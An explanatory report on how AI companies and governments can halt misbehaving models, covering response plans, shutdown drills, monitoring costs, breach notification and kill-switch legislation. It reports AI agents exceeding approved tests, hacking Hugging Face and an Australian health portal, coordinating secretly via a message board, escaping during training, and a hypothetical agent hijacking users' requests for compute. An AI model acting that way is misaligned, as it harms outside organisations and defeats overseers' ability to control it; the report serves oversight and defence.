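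| Decide | Investigators who can tell misuse from ordinary work | A named person with authority at every hour, and an automatic cut-off if nobody answers |
| Get outside help | Contacts at other companies and the police | Contacts at cloud hosts and at organisations the model may have harmed |
| Protect the innocent | An appeals process | A usable earlier version and a plan for customers |

AI companies use most of the preparations for bans every day. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so it would soon find out if its appeals form broke. But companies need to rehearse halting a model, because they may go a year without doing it. In that time, the list of instances can go out of date, the person with authority to order a halt can change jobs, and the earlier version of the model can stop working with newer tools.

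The software that assigns machines can keep the list of instances current by blocking any model that isn't on it. It can also provide the automatic cut-off by giving each run 15 minutes' permission at a time, which a monitor has to renew. The monitor stops renewing it if a severe alert goes unanswered. If the monitor crashes, the permission expires and the run ends, so a fault in the mechanism can't leave an agent running, as happened at OpenAI on 20 September. But a crashed monitor will also end harmless runs, which lose any work since their last save.

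### The four stages of a response plan

O'Brien and colleagues based their four-stage plan on a computer security incident guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

To prepare, the developer works out how a disaster could happen and traces it back to specific weaknesses, such as a disloyal employee or a flaw in the login system. It then decides what evidence will trigger which restriction. In one example, if there is proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The developer also writes a plan that lists who is on the response team and who makes each decision. Staff practise the plan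 on the incidents that are most likely or would do the most damage.

Monitoring draws on users' complaints, traffic, news reports, outside researchers and repeated tests of the released model. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms and approved activity, such as a planned break-in test. They need to check approved activity more closely with AI than with ordinary software, because an agent can begin an approved test and then do things that nobody approved, as happened in ExploitGym.

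In the execution stage, the company informs government agencies and other developers, judges how serious the incident is, contains it and repairs the cause. Containment and repair can each succeed without the other. For example, if a user has already circulated a pathogen design, changing the model can keep the next user from getting one, even though closing the first user's account won't stop the design from spreading.

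To begin recovery, the company tests the repair before the model returns, ideally with outside testers. It also reviews why its planning missed the problem and compensates customers. O'Brien and colleagues advise deciding on the compensation in advance. They also want contracts that guarantee minimum uptime to exempt emergencies, so that a developer isn't pressured to restore a dangerous model.

One of the paper's imagined cases shows the plan being used overnight. A user asks an agent to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the agent intercepts other users' requests to the model and replaces them with pieces of its own task. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of the model's answers are unrelated to what users asked, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except approved essential customers once 3% of answers are unsatisfactory.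 By 5 am, the security team has concluded that somebody is hacking the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without them. Staff later discover that the model itself was intercepting the requests.

The team leader could act before anyone knew the cause because the plan allowed it. The automatic limit is less convincing. Only about a tenth of the unrelated answers reach a person who can complain, since the rest go to other software. Even if every affected person complains, complaints reach only 1.5% of all answers in the first hour and 3% near the end of the second. A limit that counts only the answers people read would trigger the alarm almost immediately. Staff can find such errors by testing a trigger on a few invented incidents before they rely on it.

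O'Brien and colleagues describe who can halt work in other industries, but they do not recommend who should have the power to stop a model. Toyota let any production-line worker pause the line by pulling a cord. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but restarting it required an investigation and a review by regulators. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials.

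An AI company can let any on-call employee pause a run and require several people to agree to restart it. The risk that a careless or malicious employee could do a lot of damage is a good reason to require two people to shut down a whole product, but a weak reason to restrict who can pause a single test.

### OpenAI's changes after the July attack

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its August 2026 report on the attack, the company acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misaligned models to the plan.

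The procedure will set severity levels and a response for each. Its triggers will include an agent trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission or bypassing another organisation's security. If unauthorised coordination had been a trigger on 27 June, the on-call staff who found the agents' message board would have had to refer the case to more senior staff.

The procedure will also name the teams that must take part and who can make the main decisions, including when to notify outsiders. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, so staff don't have to find each one. It is also adding tripwires, which in computer security are usually decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate program would use.

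In August, OpenAI was still developing the severity levels and the tools for halting runs, while paging and expanded monitoring were further along.

The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, so a company that spends $50 million a month running agents would pay another $10 million to monitor them all. Monitoring a random tenth of the runs would cost only $1 million and would work well for detecting a fault that many agents share. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, so such a sample would have included roughly 120 of them. But it would have a 90% chance of missing a single agent that escapes on its own. Full monitoring is therefore easiest to justify for the most capable models, where one escape could do serious damage.

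### What studies and exercises recommend

OpenAI wrote its new procedure after an attack, but researchers had pointed out some of the same gaps a year earlier. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied detection, escalation and containment for RAND, an American policy institute. Their policy analysis, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that developers' safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk, and that there was no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. It recommends that developers write clear escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is an argument for pausing early.

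RAND has also tested how officials might react, in four runs of a two-hour exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players advised the US president as members of his National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

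The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Until they knew which it was, they looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services. An AI company can also prepare measures that don't depend on the cause. For example, pausing an agent and saving its files is useful whether a thief or the model itself is directing the agent.

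Players also wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down selectively, and thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to do this. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, although two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

The exercise had 50 players, including seven current or former senior officials, but 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Note-takers recorded what the players discussed, and the researchers looked for common themes. This method is good at showing what decision-makers would find missing in a crisis, but it can't show whether the plans the players asked for would work, because nobody had to carry one out.

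In the *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions and scenarios in the literature and plotted 12 of the scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. They sorted losses of control into three degrees. A deviation does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, though not impossible. A strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

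Researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies lead a model to escape control, so the playbook concentrates on what people can limit now. Before giving an agent a tool, an operator should ask whether the task requires it, list everything the agent could do with it, grant only the permissions it needs, and consider how a failure could spread to connected systems. These limits help even if the model's goals are sound, because it can still malfunction. For failures the limits don't prevent, Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that cover a wide range of cases and are easy to put into effect.

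The boundaries between the three degrees are approximate, because the scenarios in the playbook are mostly about the future and economic damage is a crude measure of harm. The advice on permissions doesn't depend on these boundaries.

Having a response plan does not guarantee that anyone can carry it out. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". The report summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the law, held in London in December 2025. The participants included staff from AI companies, national AI safety institutes and international bodies. The organisers transcribed and anonymised their comments and reported the ideas that gathered notable support, so the report reflects informed opinion rather than a survey or a consensus.

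The group also found that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Confidentiality clauses typically prevent a developer and its business customers from seeing each other's data. A written plan to "stop all affected instances" may therefore fail because staff can't find out which instances are affected.

### Telling the people a model has harmed

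Stopping a model does nothing for an organisation that doesn't know the model has attacked it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, did not find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through emails and text messages released to parliament:

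| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August (11 August in the US) | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 4 days |
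| The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |

The total delay before the email was 83 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher because it starts from the American date. Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, but not the 29 days between finding it and sending the email.

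OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had a lot to check, since its review covered billions of runs and had turned up activity on several Australian government websites. But Services Australia only needed to know which server was vulnerable and how the agent had got in. The flaw let anyone run commands on the server without a password, so an attacker who found it during that time could also have used it.

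The breach did little damage. The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The delay would have been much more dangerous if the agent had taken passwords or left itself a way back in.

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for security tips. The agency checked that address once a day, and it also received hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's Sam Altman had admitted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch". The agency had failed too, by not noticing the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

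In July, OpenAI had been much faster. It told Hugging Face about its agents' part in that attack on the day it discovered the link, when the two companies were already in contact. A developer can't know in advance whom its agents will attack, but it can keep a list of national cyber-security centres and agree with them on how to pass on urgent warnings. It can also prepare a short first notice that gives the affected address, the time, the method and a phone number. Staff should send this notice within a day of finding credible evidence, mark it as unconfirmed, and keep trying until a person acknowledges it. They can send the detailed findings later.

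Some early notices will turn out to be wrong and waste the recipient's time, but that is usually less harmful than leaving a flaw unfixed for a month. But announcing a flaw publicly before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI's framework for publishing such incidents puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track, which is sensible as long as the affected organisation is told privately at once. Australia may eventually set a legal deadline, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, but a company can set its own now.

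### A drill for judging an organisation

The best way to test a plan is to stage an incident without warning the responders. To test a halt, the organisers hide 20 harmless copies of a model around the company's systems. Some should be hard to find, such as a checkpoint saved under another name, a copy with almost no traffic, a helper agent and a scheduled job that restarts its agent. The organisers then trigger a severe alert at night. In one round nobody answers the page, and in another the usual stop control doesn't work.

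To test a ban, testers open ten accounts that secretly work together on a harmless imitation of a misuse campaign. The accounts use different emails but share a few traces that an investigator could find. The testers also open five innocent accounts that do similar work. To test the appeals process, the organisers have one of the innocent accounts banned without telling the staff who review appeals.

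| What to measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alert to a confirmed stop of one test | 15 minutes or less | Longer, or nobody can confirm it |
| Time from the alert to a confirmed stop of every known copy | 60 minutes or less | Longer |
| Share of the hidden copies found within a day | All 20 | 19 or fewer |
| Old credentials that still work after the stop | None | One or more |
| Result if nobody answers the page | The run ends by itself within 15 minutes | The run continues |
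| Result if the usual stop control fails | Staff stop the run another way within 30 minutes | They have no other way |
| Moving test customers to the earlier version | Their software works within the promised time | It fails or takes longer |
| First notice to an outside organisation | A person there acknowledges it within 24 hours | Only an automatic reply, or none |
| Linked accounts closed within a day | At least 9 of 10 | 8 or fewer |
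| Innocent accounts that staff ban by mistake | None | One or more |
| Appeal by the wrongly banned account | Restored within two working days, with an explanation | Rejected, or no answer |

These limits are judgement calls, not industry standards. Fifteen minutes is a demanding target, but in July the agents needed only 29 minutes to upload a malicious file to Hugging Face and share working credentials from its servers. The one-hour limit for stopping every known copy is roughly the time AISI needed in its small test.

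A stop is confirmed when staff have checked the machines and found nothing running, and the agent's old credentials no longer work, not when someone presses a button. Finding only 19 of 20 copies of an agent is a failure because the missing one could continue the others' work. Missing one of ten misusers' accounts is less serious because investigators can close it when it becomes active again.

Finding every copy in one drill is weak evidence that staff can do it reliably. If they typically miss one copy in ten, they have a 12% chance of finding all 20 in one drill, and about a 1.5% chance of finding all 40 across two drills with new hiding places. The organisers should also change the scenario each time so that staff don't just learn how to pass one particular drill.

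Outsiders can rarely run a shutdown drill, but a customer, insurer or regulator can ask for the records. They should look for the date of the last unannounced drill, the number of running copies of the model that staff missed, the time to a confirmed stop, and what the company fixed before repeating the drill.

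## Who can order an AI model to be stopped

AI companies themselves made nearly all the decisions to ban users or halt models in 2025 and 2026. A company can ban a user because the user accepted its terms, and it can stop a model it hosts because it controls the machines. In the United States, no agency has general power to step in if the company does neither. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law even guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

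Governments have some limited powers to stop AI models. The United States has used export law to take two models offline, the European Union can recall a model from its market, and Chinese regulators can suspend public AI services. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, but none is law.

### The American export order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It did not order a shutdown, but it led Anthropic to take both models offline for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

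Officials can send such a letter without publishing a rule or consulting anyone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world, nor had it ever treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not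 an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy the model's abilities by training its own model on those answers (distillation). The essay considers this argument weak because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code (the form that computers run), yet export rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

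Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal argument plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But that would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

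Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for stopping a misbehaving model. It restricts who may use the model, so a dangerous research model could keep running as long as only American staff used it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint. Open-weight models have none, and have escaped export controls so far, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes. The government can therefore act fastest against developers that have kept control of their models, and these developers are also best able to fix a fault themselves.

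### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Commission can enforce the European Union (EU) AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and agents. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

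Before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk, it has to evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not repeat this condition for the harshest measure, a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would still want strong evidence, because the provider could challenge the decision in court.

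Article 93 sets no timetable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can then make them binding. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that this dialogue will usually come before an order. The Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). That regulation normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond, so a recall will take weeks unless the Commission uses the exception for urgent cases.

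The Commission has not yet recalled a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September, after reports about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

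That investigation may show whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to European Commission guidance, the rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, whether paid or free. The Act can therefore cover open-weight models, although a recall can't remove copies from other people's machines. It may not cover a research model that its developer has never offered to anyone, even if the model attacks a European company.

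The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

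Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met these deadlines. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

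### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give any official the power to stop a model. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

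Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

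New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July, agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about 12 hours, so even a 24-hour deadline would have been too long. Reports on this timescale are more useful for warning other possible victims and preventing a repeat than for stopping an incident in progress.

### China's emergency guidance

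China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines on responding to emergencies in generative AI services.

The non-binding guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. They advise companies to prepare for an emergency, monitor for early signs, respond quickly and assess their own performance afterwards. They also recommend automatic monitoring of what users send to a model and what it produces.

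China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a violation. Providers must also act against users who break the law, for example by limiting or ending their access. Some providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The rules do not apply to models that developers use only internally.

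Zhang and colleagues consider these measures too focused on illegal content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to how they will respond if a model becomes dangerously capable. This would do more to prevent an emergency than to end one, and they compare it to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI is closer to a stopping rule. It sets "red lines", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and a developer whose model crosses one may have to restrict further development or release.

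### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for stopping a model is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order, so officials could not stop a model directly.

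The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system or a product built on one, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company that has spent billions on a model but sold nothing yet would be exempt. So would a developer that only publishes model weights for download, unless officials interpret "similar means" broadly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, would revise these definitions every year.

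Each company would have to be able to suspend particular accounts, end users' access, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident:

- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
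- shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023 for their graded restrictions. But CISA would only have to consider the framework, so the agency's final rules might require no more than the basic controls.

The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

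- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

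The last definition is very broad because it does not require harm. An assistant that deletes files without being asked could arguably qualify. The definition might also include misuse, since a criminal's goal is not one the developer intended. Officials would need a narrower rule, or companies would have to report thousands of minor faults.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the department issued an order, the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and notify users where it could. Inspectors would then check that it had complied. This check is sensible, given that OpenAI found a checkpoint still running in July after reporting that it had shut down the whole family.

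The fines go up to $2 million a day for violating the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. These sums are small for the largest companies. OpenAI takes in roughly $137 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by turning off every product. The government could also seek a court order, and that threat would probably matter more.

### Why the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it

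Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a security test. OpenAI could argue that the exception covered the whole attack.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could reasonably reply that agents are no longer in one once they have broken into another company. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either reading.

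The second difficulty is that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The bill applies to companies that offer a covered system to others and earn money from it. If a court applied that test to each model separately, the bill would not cover the research model, though it might cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both problems and lists whether the bill covers internal testing as an open question.

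The escape on 20 September would fit under the bill more easily in one respect, because it happened in training rather than testing. Congress could settle both points with a few words, by ending the testing exception as soon as a model reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test, and by covering every large model that a qualifying company runs, including unreleased ones.

### Supporters and critics of the bill

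Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so companies need a working kill switch and the government needs clear authority to use it. Moran says AI should keep advancing as long as people can control it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* gives the case against the bill, mainly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer argues that the agents in July were told to find security flaws and did so, and that this does not justify a government kill switch. His account understates what happened, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

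He also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop an attack, and he is probably right. Homeland Security would have to learn of the incident, consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence services, and decide what to do. AI agents could do a lot of damage in that time. The requirement that companies have their own working controls is therefore more useful than the power to issue orders.

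Thierer fears that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That could happen if the government accepted a written plan as proof of compliance. But competition had not produced a reliable switch either, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, when there was no such law. A rule requiring companies to demonstrate a stop regularly would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

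He also objects that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. Maintaining a stop control costs little for a company that earns $500 million from a model. A badly judged shutdown would cost it far more, particularly if customers moved to a Chinese model that the US government could not turn off.

At the end of November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does, CISA's first rules would be due by early April. Moran has also proposed an *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. If both bills passed unchanged, a company might have to report the same incident to two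 departments.

### The White House accord and three other bills

The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company's stop control doesn't work, but the accord gives nobody the power to order a model to be stopped.

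Three proposals in Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones, which she calls a "federal floor", Broadband Breakfast reports. The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place.

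Blocking a model before release avoids much of the disruption of a recall, because no customers depend on the model yet. Only an order blocking release could keep a dangerous model's weights from becoming public. But regulators would have to judge the model before seeing how the public uses it. Harm can also occur before release, as it did in the July attack, when the main model involved had not yet been offered to anyone.

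### How the powers compare

| Rule and status | Who can order what | Trigger | Speed | Open-weight models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own terms and controls | The company can ban users and stop its models | Its own judgement | Minutes to days | Only its own copies | Yes |
| US export controls (in force, but this use is disputed) | The Commerce Department can require a licence for foreign users | A national-security risk | 90 minutes in June | Not in practice after publication | Only use by foreign staff |
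| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed time, probably weeks | Yes, but not other people's copies | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nobody can order a stop | A critical incident requires a report | Report in 24 hours or 15 days | Reports only | Reports only |
| China's 2023 rules (in force) | Regulators can suspend a public service | A serious or uncorrected violation | No fixed time | Public services that use them | No |
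| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security can order anything from suspending accounts to shutdown | A covered incident | "As soon as practicable" | Mainly if a large company hosts them | Doubtful |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A new regulator can block a model | Failure to win approval | Before release | Potentially, before publication | Unclear |

No government in the table has a clear and tested power to stop a misbehaving model inside a developer's own research environment, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. The developer can stop the model in minutes, so laws requiring a working, regularly tested stop control would help more in the first hour than a power to issue orders. Government orders are more useful if a company refuses to act or has a commercial reason to delay.

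### Political misuse and the safeguards against it

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company. The June export order gave Anthropic's supporters reason to suspect this. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

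The government's account is also plausible. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Without a published standard, nobody outside the dispute could check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models the government left alone.

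The power to stop a model also gives officials leverage over a company's later decisions. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Sobhan reported that the department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these commitments. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored its voluntary process for sharing models before release. This cooperation may improve safety, but companies that join the process under such a threat are not really volunteering.

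In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies proportionate to the danger. The Kill Switch Act would improve on the June letter by listing the triggers for an order, requiring a proportionate response and obliging the department to explain each order to Congress. A proportionate order in June might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, which the company eventually did.

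The bill's provisions on review are weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The department then has five days to reply, and if it doesn't, the request is treated as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Letting an appeal suspend the order would be dangerous in an emergency. A better safeguard would be for every order to expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act immediately, but would soon have to show a judge its evidence to keep the order in force.

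Congress should also limit orders against individual users to accounts that contributed to a covered incident or are likely to make it worse. After such an incident, the bill would let the department order a company to suspend any account that officials believe might break the law or the company's own terms, even if the account had no connection with the incident. An administration could use this power against a journalist or a political opponent. Reason magazine also raises constitutional free speech concerns and notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of such fears.

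Political pressure can also prevent a justified order. After the EU fined Google €890 million in 2026, Trump accused the bloc of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. The Commission might therefore hesitate to recall a dangerous American model. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access in June a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needs its own AI.

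Anthropic does not oppose government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the process use third-party assessments and protect against political favouritism. Independent assessors could make a biased order harder to defend if the government could not choose them for each case. They would rarely finish before an emergency order had to take effect, but they could report while the model was paused, in time for a judge to decide whether the order should continue.
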